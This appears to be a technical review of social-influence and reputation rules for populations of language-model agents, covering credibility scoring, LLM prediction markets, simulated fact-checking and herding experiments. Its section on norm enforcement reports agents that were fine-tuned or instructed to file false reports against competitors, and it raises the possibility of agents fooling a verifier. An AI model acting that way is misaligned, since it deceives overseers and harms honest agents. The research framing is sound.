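Under the stake rule, an agent's stake grows when the line of research it backs progresses. Supporters of the false line also gain stake as long as that line progresses. Suppose both lines have reached a progress of 2 and the true one has 40% of the resources. Under the growth equations, an agent with confidence 0.5 gains 5.3% on its stake if it backs the true line and 4.8% if it backs the false one. He et al. also list a cost of staking and a delay before stakes settle, but neither appears in the formulas.

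Under Credibility Governance, the social signal is a running average of changes in support, whereas the other three rules use a vote share. Each change counts for more if the line's supporters have high credibility, and each round the program keeps 60% of the old signal. An agent gains credibility when its line's signal rises and loses credibility when that signal falls.

The early-supporter bonus depends on how much support the line has now, not on when the agent joined. Supporters get 95% of the basic credibility change if their line has 10% of the resources, and 64% if it has 90%. The same factor applies to losses, so an agent that backs an unpopular line can lose more credibility as well as gain more.

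In the penalty, S is presumably the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when support is flat. The penalty therefore applies even without a surge, as long as the supporters' average credibility is below 1. Everyone starts at exactly 1, so even an enormous surge in the first round would trigger no penalty. Once average credibility passes 1, the penalty becomes a small reward.

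### What the printed formulas leave open

Anyone rebuilding these rules has to settle several things that the paper doesn't:

- The penalty's strength (g above) appears as γ, which is also the symbol for how strongly resources speed up research. That other γ has a value of 0.8, and the penalty has no value of its own.
- The slope inside the penalty (h above) appears as α, the symbol for confidence, and has no value.
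- The symbol λ is the exponent in the weight formula, with a value of 2, but the text beside the signal formula calls it a learning rate.
- A "penalty for switching" of 0.3 stands in the list of parameters and in none of the formulas.
- No starting value is given for r. If the program started it at zero, the first vote would itself count as a surge, and the false line would open with a signal of 0.28 against 0.12 for the true one.

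The most important ambiguity is which vote determines whether an agent gains credibility. In the text, agents gain credibility when the line they supported in the previous round does well, but the formula uses the line they support in the current round. Suppose ten agents switch from the false line to the true one. Under the formula, they immediately gain credibility for a rise they caused themselves. Under the rule in the text, they lose credibility because the line they previously supported shrank. The formula therefore rewards agents for joining a line as it grows, not just for supporting it beforehand.

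### One round in numbers

The calculations in this subsection and the next two are original to this reference. They use the printed formulas and values, and assign credit according to the formula.

Suppose support for the true line rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in the first round. Everyone's credibility is still 1, so supporter quality is 1 and the penalty is 0. The true line's new signal is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (0.10 × 1 − 0) = 0.04,

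and the false line's is −0.04. Each supporter of the true line gains credibility of

0.1 × 0.04 × e^(−0.5 × 0.40) = 0.0033,

which takes it from 1 to 1.0033. Its weight therefore grows by a factor of e^(2 × 0.0033), or about 0.7%. A supporter of the false line loses 0.0030 credibility and 0.6% of its weight.

Overall, a vote for the true line now counts 1.3% more than a vote for the false one. If everybody voted the same way again with the same confidence, the ten-point swing in opinion would raise the true line's share by only a third of a point, from 40% to 40.3%.

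### Why the gains don't build up

Under these formulas, the 1% changes in weight each round mostly cancel out over thirty rounds instead of adding up to a large shift. Credibility follows the change in the signal, and the signal follows the change in support. Once support stops rising, the signal shrinks by 40% a round towards zero, and agents who gained credibility while the signal was rising lose most of it as the signal falls.

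In a very successful run, support for the true line climbs by ten points a round from 30% to 90% and then stays there. Supporter quality remains within about 1% of its starting value, so we can safely hold it at 1 and leave out the penalty.

| Agent | Credibility after round 6 | Credibility at round 30 | Change in weight over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the true line | 1.0074 | 1.0013 | +0.3% |
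| Always backs the false line | 0.9925 | 1.0015 | +0.3% |
| Backs the true line for six rounds, then the false one | 1.0074 | 1.0164 | +3.3% |

At the end of the run, agents who were right throughout have no more influence than agents who were wrong throughout. The false line's signal was negative during the climb and then returned to zero, and the formula counts that rise in favor of the line's supporters. An agent gains the most by abandoning the true line as soon as support for it levels off.

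Faster change would not help much either. If the whole population moved to the true line in a single round, that line's original supporters would gain about 3.5% in weight and then lose most of that gain.

This is hard to reconcile with the results He and colleagues report. Support for the true line grew much less when they switched off credibility updates, and removing the penalty also hurt. Differences in weight of around 1% could have such effects only in a population almost exactly at a tipping point. It seems more likely that the program used different values or a different formula from those in the paper. They also explain one result by saying that the penalty on the true line becomes negligible as its supporters gain credibility, but with a starting credibility of 1, the penalty would be zero from the start. Logging every agent's credibility in a single run of the public code would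 show whether the program differs from the paper.

### Confidence can outweigh everything else

Stated confidence, which also multiplies the weights under the stake and credibility rules, can shift them far more. If the 40 supporters of the true line state a confidence of 0.9 and the 60 supporters of the false line state 0.6, the two sides get equal resources, because each vote for the true line counts 50% more than a vote for the false one. Credibility would have to differ by 0.20 between the two sides to produce the same ratio, more than thirty times the gap that developed in the worked round.

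Under the stake rule, an agent's stated confidence affects both its weight and how fast its stake grows. An agent that always states 0.9 has 1.8 times the weight of an agent with the same stake that always states 0.5. Over five units of progress, its stake also grows to about 1.2 times the other agent's.

This helps only if confident agents are more often right. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking five open models each question 25 times and combining the answers in several ways. On 100 factual yes-or-no questions, weighting answers by stated confidence changed a model's accuracy by between −3 and +4 percentage points compared with a plain majority vote, which is within the noise for so few questions. On 35 very hard questions, it didn't improve accuracy for any of the five models. They also found that stated confidence reflected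 how many others would agree almost as much as it reflected correctness. If POLIS agents behave similarly, they could become more confident when they see their line gain support, and that would give the line more resources in the next round.

Giving confident learners more influence can do harm even when confidence is a real sign of being right. *Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 400 learners in two communities who repeatedly chose between two options and watched what their neighbours chose. These learners follow equations and are not language models. When the outcome was in doubt, both communities settled on the worse option in 83% of 300 runs if confident learners had more influence, compared with 73% if confidence did not affect influence. In a similar scenario, the learners' average confidence early in the run was 0.98 for right choices and 0.73 for wrong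 ones, but some early mistakes were still confident enough to spread before experience could correct them.

### Rewarding growth in support instead of being right

Under the printed formula for Credibility Governance, an agent gains credibility if the line it backs then attracts more support, whether or not that line is the better one. In a conference abstract for the same work, He and colleagues describe the rule as "growing influence through demonstrated correctness", although the formula contains no test of correctness.

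He and colleagues reward changes in support because support is visible immediately. On a forum or in a grant committee, the real outcome may take years to arrive, and early signs of it are unreliable. They reason that support shifts when people learn something new, so a shift is a rough sign that evidence has arrived. They don't reward the level of support, so backing an already popular claim earns nothing by itself. When they rewarded research progress directly, the population learned less well.

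That argument holds as long as opinion moves because of evidence. But opinion also moves when agents copy one another or make the same mistake, and the formula does not distinguish between these causes. POLIS agents all read the same figures, so a misleading figure can push many of them towards the false claim together. Agents who already backed that claim then gain influence because they predicted the shift.

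Designers of payments for honest opinions have long dealt with this problem. The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays a person whose answer matches someone else's. Peer prediction adds a model of how people form their opinions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that the basic version assumes everyone starts with the same expectations and then receives a separate noisy signal of the same fact. Honest reports should then be correlated, because the signals have a common cause. For example, two reviewers who read a good paper will probably both like it, so their agreement is some evidence of the paper's quality.

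Peer prediction has a weak point, which is that people can agree on something easier to observe than the truth. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that peer prediction cannot rule this out whenever people share an easily observed cue, such as the label on an item they are supposed to inspect. The published signal in POLIS is such a cue. Gao and colleagues also found that a cruder method gives people a stronger incentive to be honest. A trusted judge checks a random sample of cases, and each person's pay in those cases depends on agreeing with the judge. In the other cases, everyone is paid regardless of what they report. This method also needed fewer checks than many peer-prediction schemes that use a judge.

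The early-supporter bonus resembles a better-founded rule that rewards people for minority predictions that turn out to be accurate. Mann and Helbing (2016) propose this rule in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* and show in a mathematical model that it keeps opinions diverse enough for the group to predict almost as well as possible. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) studies people deciding one after another and reaches a similar conclusion, again provided that the reward depends on being right. Credibility Governance also gives an extra reward for backing an unpopular claim, but bases it on the claim's later popularity instead of its accuracy, so an agent that backs a claim just before it becomes popular does well even if the claim is false.

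On Steemit, a social media platform built on a blockchain, real users who vote for a post early earn more from its later success, according to *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019). To discourage instant voting, Steemit lets users keep only a thirtieth of the reward if they vote one minute after publication, and all of it if they wait thirty minutes. Credibility Governance has no such waiting period.

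### Do the agents know they are being rewarded?

A reward can change how agents behave, or it can leave their behaviour unchanged and shift influence towards those who happen to behave in the rewarded way. People would look for rising claims once they learned that joining them earns credibility. POLIS agents probably don't, because the paper lists what they read each round and their own credibility isn't on the list.

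*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) makes this distinction for a voting method called Surprisingly Popular, which picks the answer that gets more votes than voters predicted. The method comes from work on incentives, and the paper argues that it suits language models poorly because they have no motive to give a wrong answer on purpose. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested related methods, which also ask voters to predict one another's answers, on 871 code-review items judged by four language models. All were about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote.

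The crowd-prediction objection to POLIS as it stands is that the rule shifts influence towards agents that anticipate other agents, and language models seem to be better at that than at finding the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models what percentage of language models would answer yes to a question. The models' predictions closely followed the actual votes, but their confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to whether they were right.

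Rewards can sometimes encourage honesty even when the truth is unknown. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other answers, and reports that this favours honest and informative answers over deceptive ones. This is a much more careful use of agreement than counting who gained support.

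### The same votes can produce opposite displays

After the round in which support for the true line rose from 30% to 40%, agents under equal upvotes see 40% for the true line and 60% for the false one, while agents under Credibility Governance see +0.04 for the true line and −0.04 for the false one. An agent that tends to follow whichever side looks stronger would back the false line under equal upvotes and the true line under Credibility Governance, even if both rules counted all votes equally.

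The display also affects the evidence, because each progress figure includes a fifth of the social signal. In this example, upvotes add 0.08 to the true line's figure and 0.12 to the false line's. This gives the false line an advantage of 0.04, nearly as large as the typical reading error of 0.05. Credibility Governance gives the true line an advantage of 0.016. The general formula also applies this effect to the stake rule, but the paper's comparison of the rules lists it only for upvotes and Credibility Governance.

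Hiding the majority helps when the majority is wrong but is a disadvantage once it is right. If support for the true line falls from 90% to 88% after a long stable period, upvotes still show it far ahead, while Credibility Governance shows the false line gaining.

The four rules in He and colleagues' study therefore differ in what agents see, how votes count, whether confidence matters and what earns influence. If Credibility Governance does better than upvotes, any of these differences could be the reason. They also tested Credibility Governance with parts removed, which narrows down the possible reasons somewhat, but every version they tested kept the momentum display.

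### A design that separates the parts

A factorial design runs every combination of the features, so that the effect of each feature can be measured with the others held fixed. The table shows nine combinations. Each should be run twice, with and without confidence multiplying the weights, which makes eighteen conditions.

| What agents see | All agents have equal scores | Score rises when support for the agent's line grows | Score rises when the agent's line makes progress |
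|---|---|---|---|
| No social signal | No shared signal | New | New |
| Current share of votes | Equal upvotes | New | Close to the stake rule (with confidence) |
| Recent change in support | Credibility Governance without credibility updates (with confidence) | Credibility Governance (with confidence) | Credibility Governance with progress as the reward (with confidence) |

Comparing the rows measures the effect of the display. Comparing the left-hand column with the other two measures the effect of letting earned scores change the weights, and comparing those two measures the effect of what agents earn scores for. The program can use the change in support to score agents without showing it to them.

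The most informative new condition is the bottom-left one with confidence switched off. Agents see the change in support, and every vote counts the same, so it differs from equal upvotes only in what agents see. If a population that starts with a false majority recovers as well in this condition as under full Credibility Governance, the credibility scores add little.

A fair comparison requires three things to be the same in every condition. The leak from the social signal into the progress figures should be zero, because otherwise changing the display also changes the evidence. Both right-hand columns should use the same formula to turn scores into weights, although the actual stake rule multiplies by the stake and Credibility Governance uses an exponential. The two kinds of reward should also be scaled to spread the weights out by the same amount. At the printed values, one round changes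 a stake by about 5% and a credibility weight by less than 1%, so without rescaling, a stronger reward could be mistaken for a better one.

Running each condition ten times takes 180 runs and 540,000 model calls, four and a half times as many as comparing the four original rules. Each run contributes to several comparisons. The estimate of confidence's effect, for instance, uses all 180 runs, 90 with confidence and 90 without. A designer with less money could drop the top row and the right-hand column, which leaves eight conditions and 240,000 calls and still separates the effects of display, weighting and confidence.

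Bontemps and Banerjee get more out of each run by drawing all its random numbers in advance and reusing them in every version of the model, so that differences between versions don't come from different random draws. With language-model agents, the designer can do this for the personas, the starting beliefs and the noise in the evidence, but not for the randomness in the language model's replies.

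To study incentives, the designer would also vary whether the prompt tells agents their score and how they earned it. This matters most when the agents stand in for people, who would certainly find out. Agents in the left-hand column could then have a public score that doesn't affect the weight of their votes, and any change in the outcome would come from their trying to raise it.

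## Markets, fact-checking and audited reputation as rules

In POLIS, finding out whether a claim was true never changes an agent's influence. Other rules bring in outside information about whether claims are true. A prediction market pays traders once the question is settled, a fact-checker judges posts as they appear, and an audited reputation changes as someone verifies an agent's reports.

### How a price collects private information

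In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave teams of three language-model agents private facts about a company and let them trade on whether its profits would exceed a target. A Yes share pays £1 if profits exceed the target and nothing otherwise, so its price works as a probability.

The agents take turns trading with a program that adjusts the price using a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who buys Yes shares until the price has risen from p to q makes 100 × ln(q/p) pounds if the answer is yes and loses 100 × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) pounds if it is no.

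Suppose the price is 0.50 and a trader thinks yes is 75% likely. Buying until the price reaches 0.75 gains £41 if the answer is yes and loses £69 if it is no, for an expected profit of £13. Continuing to buy until it reaches 0.90 cuts the expected profit to £4. A trader who cares only about the current trade therefore does best by stopping when the price matches its own belief, so others can infer that belief from the price. Under the POLIS stake rule, by contrast, backing the worse line is still rewarded as long as that line progresses.

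Galanis used four puzzles of increasing difficulty. In each, sales in countries A, B and C are either strong or weak, with equal chances. In the Easy puzzle, profits beat the target if sales are strong in at least two countries, and each trader knows about one country. In fact, all three are strong:

1. Trader 1 knows that A is strong. The chance that B or C is also strong is 75%, so it moves the price to 0.75.
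2. Trader 2 sees 0.75 and infers that A is strong, because a weak A would have led to 0.25. It knows that B is strong, so it moves the price to 1.
3. Trader 3 has nothing to add.

In the Very Hard puzzle, profits beat the target only if exactly two countries are strong, and each trader knows about the two countries other than its own. All three are strong again, so the right answer is now no:

1. Trader 1 sees that B and C are strong. Everything depends on A, so it sets the price at 0.50. This tells the others that B and C aren't both weak, since the price would then have been 0.
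2. Trader 2 sees that A and C are strong. Everything depends on B, so it leaves the price at 0.50.
3. Trader 3 knows that A and B are strong and has to work out C. If C were weak, trader 2 would have concluded from the first price that B was strong, and would have moved the price to 1. It didn't, so C is strong and the price should be 0.

In the two puzzles between these, Medium and Hard, profits beat the target only if all three countries are strong, and each trader knows about one country. Country C is weak in the Medium puzzle, and all three countries are strong in the Hard one.

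### How often prices reached the truth

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, from small open ones to Gemini 3 Flash, and 576 more in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A market counted as reaching the truth if its final price was within 0.1 of the right answer, and as confidently wrong if it was within 0.1 of the wrong one.

| Puzzle | Reached the truth, January | Reached the truth, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
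|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

Galanis concludes that the agents struggle once a puzzle requires more than about two levels of reasoning about what others know, which is close to the limit found in experiments with people. The April models did no better on the Very Hard puzzle, but two thirds of their markets ended near 0.50, up from 38% in January. A trader that ignored everyone else would also choose 0.50, so the traders in most of these markets seem to have learned nothing from the price. Labs have released stronger models since April, so the limit may have moved.

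Galanis used the same signals in every market of a given type, so the puzzles differ in more than depth of reasoning. In the Medium puzzle, trader 3 always trades last and knows that C is weak, which alone settles the answer. The perfect April score therefore shows that the models can trade on an answer they already know. In the Easy and Hard puzzles, all the news is good and the answer is yes, so agents that simply bought on good news would look well informed. January's weakest teams ended with prices near 0.75 in both the Hard and Very Hard puzzles, although the correct prices were 1 and 0 respectively. Drawing new signals for every market would expose this kind of bias.

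The last trader also has too much power. Each agent starts with £1,000, enough to move the price from 0.50 to above 0.9999, so a confused agent who trades last can undo what the others worked out. An agent with £50 could move the price from 0.50 only to about 0.70.

Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the agents first read the main findings from the January markets, for example that the third trader earns the most. Accuracy did not improve, though the agents became more secretive in their public comments. The findings contained no advice on how to interpret a price, and no agent saw its own past mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents could learn from more specific feedback. Allowing comments also made no detectable difference to accuracy, although three honest comments would have been enough to solve any of the puzzles.

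More capable agents earned more when they traded against weaker ones. Every market in the experiment started with fresh budgets. If agents instead kept their winnings from one market to the next, influence would probably shift towards better-informed agents.

### Fact-checking a simulated news feed

Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, simulated a social network that starts with 50 agents and grows over 40 rounds. The agents read news posts, about 10% of them false, and can like, share or comment on them. The study compares four rules:

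- **No moderation.** Agents react as they wish.
- **Community checking.** Agents can attach notes to doubtful posts and rate one another's notes.
- **Third-party checking.** A separate language model reviews five posts per round and removes those it judges false with at least 90% confidence.
- **Hybrid checking.** Both methods run together, and 70% confidence is enough to remove a post that has a community note.

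Dividing the published totals by the number of posts gives the average number of likes, shares and comments per post:

| Rule | DeepSeek-V3, true | DeepSeek-V3, false | GPT-4o, true | GPT-4o, false | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, true | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 17.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Community | 24.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Third party | 38.3 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 40.7 | 9.7 |
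| Hybrid | 35.4 | 9.4 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 43.1 | 0.3 |

Liu, Le and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of checking suppress misinformation and increase engagement with true news. The totals support the claim about true news but not the one about misinformation. Under third-party checking, false posts received several times as many reactions as they did with no moderation, whichever model played the agents. Only community checking reduced reactions to false posts relative to true ones for all three models.

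It is also doubtful that the checks caused these changes. With Claude agents, the third-party checker correctly identified none of the false posts, yet reactions to true posts rose almost fourteenfold. The prompt may have caused this, because agents are told to watch for false content when checking is on. It could also be chance, since the totals are given without any measure of variation between runs. A control with the same prompt and a checker that does nothing would help separate these explanations.

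The checker's accuracy varied widely. With GPT-4o agents, only 22% of the posts flagged by the third-party checker were false. The true articles dated from early 2025 and the checking model from 2024, so without web access it had no information about the events in them. Web search raised the share of false posts it caught from 64% to 100%, but still only 22% of its flags were correct. When it had web search and reviewed ten posts per round instead of five, about half of its flags were correct and it caught 90% of the false posts. Hybrid checking did best with Claude agents, where it caught 81% of the false posts and every flag was correct.

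Even without moderation, false posts drew fewer reactions than true ones, but studies of real social networks have found that false news spreads faster. Liu, Le and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models cautious about doubtful content. The choice of posts may also have contributed, because the true articles were mostly popular and non-political, while the false ones came from a database of widespread misinformation.

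To compare the agents with people, the researchers surveyed 204 participants and built one agent from each person's answers. People and agents then reacted to the same 30 posts:

| Average per post | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Shares | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Comments | 3.2 | 5.1 |

Agents and people did not differ statistically significantly in likes and comments, which Liu, Le and colleagues take as evidence of realism. But with only 30 posts, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The agents also shared half as much as people did, and sharing is how a false story spreads. The comparison covered neither beliefs nor reactions to a fact-check, so it isn't evidence that people would respond to these rules as the agents did. To study belief with this set-up, a designer would have to ask the agents, before and after they read the posts, which claims they think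 are true.

### Reputation that depends on verified reports

A fact-checker that reviews everything uses a lot of resources, and one that reviews only what agents report can be flooded with false reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, propose giving more weight to reports from agents whose earlier reports proved accurate. They study AI agents in their own right, competing to sell products, attract chatbot users or catch fish. An agent can report a competitor for breaking the rules, and a confirmed report removes that competitor.

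Under the rule they call RepVote, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. When it reports a competitor, its reputation is added to that competitor's suspicion score, and the program calls the verifier once the score reaches 2/3, so a new agent's first report is just enough to trigger a check. The agent's reputation rises to 3/4 if the verifier confirms the report and falls to 1/2 if the verifier rejects it. After a rejection, the agent's next report won't trigger a check unless the target is already under some suspicion. After five rejected reports and no confirmed ones, the agent's reputation is 1/4.

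The weakness is mixed behaviour. An agent that files accurate and false reports in equal numbers settles at about 1/2 and keeps that influence however many false reports it files. Ye and Steinhardt's remedy, EscRepVote, makes each rejected report count for more than the one before. In their formula, f is replaced by k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 3, the two rules compare as follows:

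| Agent's record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 confirmed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 rejected | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 confirmed, 10 rejected | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 40 confirmed, 10 rejected | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The last row shows that the remedy also weakens honest agents. One that is right 80% of the time loses most of its influence after fifty reports, and it would take four such agents to trigger a check. This may not have mattered much in the experiments, which lasted only 15 rounds, but it would in a long simulation.

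Half the agents in each experiment were bad actors. Some had been fine-tuned on harmful material unrelated to the task, and others were told to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system. When any report was enough to remove an agent, the fine-tuned bad actors in the sales and chatbot settings filed false reports against competitors, and rule-abiding agents were removed almost as fast as rule-breakers.

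Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents, where a score of 1 matches removing agents at random. Across twelve combinations of setting and bad actor, scores ranged from 0.74 to 3.14 for removal on any report, 0.92 to 5.07 when the verifier checked every report, 1.25 to 7.65 for RepVote, and 1.77 to 4.47 for EscRepVote. EscRepVote ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve, though it was rarely the best by a wide margin. Removing any agent whose report was rejected scored as high as 6.83 against the most blatant abuse but only 0.72 in another setting, because it removed agents for honest mistakes as well as for sabotage.

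All these rules except removal on any report depend on the verifier, which was a very small language model. An agent that learned to fool it could gain reputation for false reports, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test that. They measured which agents were removed but did not measure what the remaining agents believed. A belief simulation could treat a challenge to a factual statement as a report, but it is untested whether this would lead more agents to believe the true claim.

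### Reputation without a trusted verdict

If no reliable verifier exists, a program can estimate which agents are right from their answers. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of ten agents answering the same question, three of them malicious. Weighting votes by past performance alone is risky in such a group, because the three malicious agents can outvote the other seven if each builds up more than 7/3 times the weight of each honest agent and all three then give the same wrong answer.

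MiniRep therefore also evaluates each new answer before counting it, using the answer's agreement with the others, a small language model's assessment and a check for signs of manipulation. It limits the total weight of agents built from the same model, so that their shared errors don't count as independent support. The seven agents with the highest resulting weights then decide the final answer.

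| Task | No attack, best alternative | No attack, MiniRep | Under attack, best alternative | Under attack, MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

MiniRep did substantially better in mathematics, but it made little difference or did slightly worse on the other two tasks. The gain in mathematics may come from screening current answers, which the alternatives did not do, rather than from the reputations. Although the system is designed for debate, Zhang and colleagues tested it without any, replaying stored answers to compare ways of combining them.

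MiniRep's reputations are only partly audited, because neither agreement among agents nor the small model's judgment establishes that a claim is true. If most agents and the small model make the same error, the agents that avoid it will lose reputation.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a discussion before each vote on whether to add an item to a shared knowledge base. Votes stay hidden until everyone has voted, and votes from agents with better records count for more. The only test so far used 100 scripted agents instead of language models. With discussion, 82.6% of accepted items were good, compared with 82.5% without it. When more of the agents were hostile, the figures were 80.7% and 80.3%. Neither difference was significant, but the simulation contained no actual arguments and represented discussion only as a boost to participants' accuracy, so it can't show whether language-model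 agents would benefit from talking first.

Hiding the votes mattered more than weighting them by reputation. Making votes visible lowered the share of good items from 82.6% to 74.4%, largely because a tenth of the agents were scripted to copy the voter with the highest reputation. Removing reputation weights lowered it to 79.4%. Johnson's agents gain reputation mostly by voting with the weighted majority, so an agent that is right when the majority is wrong usually loses influence, much as under Credibility Governance.

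### What each rule needs from the world

| Rule | What it needs | When that information arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | A question with an outcome everyone will accept | Once, at the end | Traders may not learn from the price, or one may dominate it |
| Fact-checking | A checker that knows more than the agents | While posts are circulating | A poor checker removes true posts and leaves false ones |
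| RepVote and EscRepVote | Many reports per agent that someone can verify | Throughout the run | Errors by the verifier become lasting reputations |
| MiniRep | Repeated tasks, varied models and a rough judge of answers | With every answer | Shared errors look like quality |

Markets need outcomes that can be resolved, and these can be hard to arrange. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a claim on a live platform for AI agents whose criterion went through four versions before anyone could judge the claim. A question such as which line of research deserves support may not resolve for years, and until then a market on it would have little basis for payouts.

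Repeated reports suit such questions better because the program can check small predictions long before the main question is settled. In POLIS, each agent could forecast the next progress figure for both lines every round and gain reputation when its forecasts were accurate. The designer would have to keep resources fixed and remove the social signal from the figures. Otherwise an agent could gain reputation by predicting popularity.

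A simulation can easily make any of these rules look better than it is, because the designer knows the truth and can supply a perfect checker. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and another 40%. A perfect checker confirms their reports at those rates, and about ten reports from each are enough to make the gap twice its standard error. If the checker is right only 70% of the time, it confirms 62% and 46% of their reports, and reaching the same threshold takes about 76 reports from each. If each agent makes one report per round, a 30-round run is much too short for the rule to tell them apart reliably.

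That calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. A checker built from the same model as the agents will tend to make the same mistakes, so more reports would only make the wrong reputations more secure. A designer should therefore run each rule with checkers of several accuracies, including one that is biased towards the false claim.

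## Measuring herding when popularity is hidden, shown or ranked

Researchers have to run the same population many times, with and without the social signal, to separate the effect of a rule from what the agents would have done anyway. Sociologists developed this method twenty years ago with human participants, using songs, and Hashemi and colleagues have now adapted it to language models.

### The Music Lab experiments

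In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) investigated why experts so often fail to predict hits. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine separate copies of the market, called worlds. In one, called the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, and visitors didn't know the other worlds existed.

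The researchers did this twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the influence worlds listed them in one column with the most downloaded song at the top. Together, the two experiments compare hidden, shown and ranked popularity.

Showing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and ranking the songs strengthened both effects. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent world, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik told KWIT (2014) that one song, "Lockdown", came first in one world and 40th in another. A researcher with only one influence world would have called it either a hit or a flop. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, found similar results in a very different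 group of 2,930 participants.

### The same design with language models

Hashemi and colleagues gave their agents only the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music, and acted once:

1. It read the 48 titles and picked exactly four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one.
3. The program added its recommendations to the counts before the next agent's turn.

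Each of the 13 models had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents. In eight of those 16, agents saw the counts beside titles in random order, and in the other eight they saw the titles ranked by count. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

In this design, popularity can affect both which lyrics an agent chooses to read and how it judges them. A song that nobody picks can't gain recommendations, however good it is. POLIS agents always see figures for both lines of research, so popularity can affect only how they judge the research.

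### Three measures on a small example

Suppose there are only three songs, and each song's share of all recommendations comes out as follows:

| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Influence world 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Influence world 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The first measure is divergence from independent judgment. For each song, take its share in the influence world and multiply it by the natural logarithm of that share divided by its independent share. Then add up the results. For world 1 this gives

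0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.34.

For world 2 it gives 0.09, so the average is 0.21. This measure is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the shares are identical. Hashemi and colleagues first add half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song with no independent recommendations would otherwise make the measure infinite.

Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, averaged over all songs. Songs A and B each differ by 50 percentage points and song C by none, so the average is 33 points, or 0.33. With eight worlds, the researchers also average over all 28 pairs of worlds.

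Two groups will differ a little by chance even if nobody influences anybody. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues made the independent world twice as large as the others, so that they could split it at random into two halves and measure the difference between them. They repeated this 1,000 times.

If world 2 had also come out at 20%, 70% and 10%, unpredictability would be zero but divergence would be 0.34. In a study of true and false claims, unpredictability alone would therefore miss a population that settles on the same false claim in every run.

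The third measure, self-correction, comes from *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019). This measure splits the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half, then compares each half's ranking with the independent ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

Suppose that in the first half of world 1, song B gets 80% of recommendations, C gets 15% and A gets 5%. In the second half, B gets 60%, A gets 35% and C gets 5%. The order changes from B, C, A to B, A, C, and its correlation with the independent order rises from −0.5 to 0.5. The ranking has moved closer to the independent order, although B still leads. The second-half shares have to exclude first-half choices, because a running total would hide much of the change.

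### How strongly the models herded

Hashemi and colleagues calculated the same measures for people from the public Music Lab data, available through Salganik's *musiclab* page. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure when counts were shown and about four times when songs were ranked.

The second ratio is smaller because ranking had a much larger effect on people than on the models. It raised the models' divergence by about 65%, and the two ratios imply that it raised people's more than threefold. One reason is that people tend to pick from the top of a list, which they did strongly in the independent worlds even though the order was random, while most models did not. MIT News reported an earlier reanalysis suggesting that the order of the songs may have mattered as much for unpredictability as the download counts. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, in *Taming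 the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, also concluded from an experiment that social influence need not make outcomes unpredictable.

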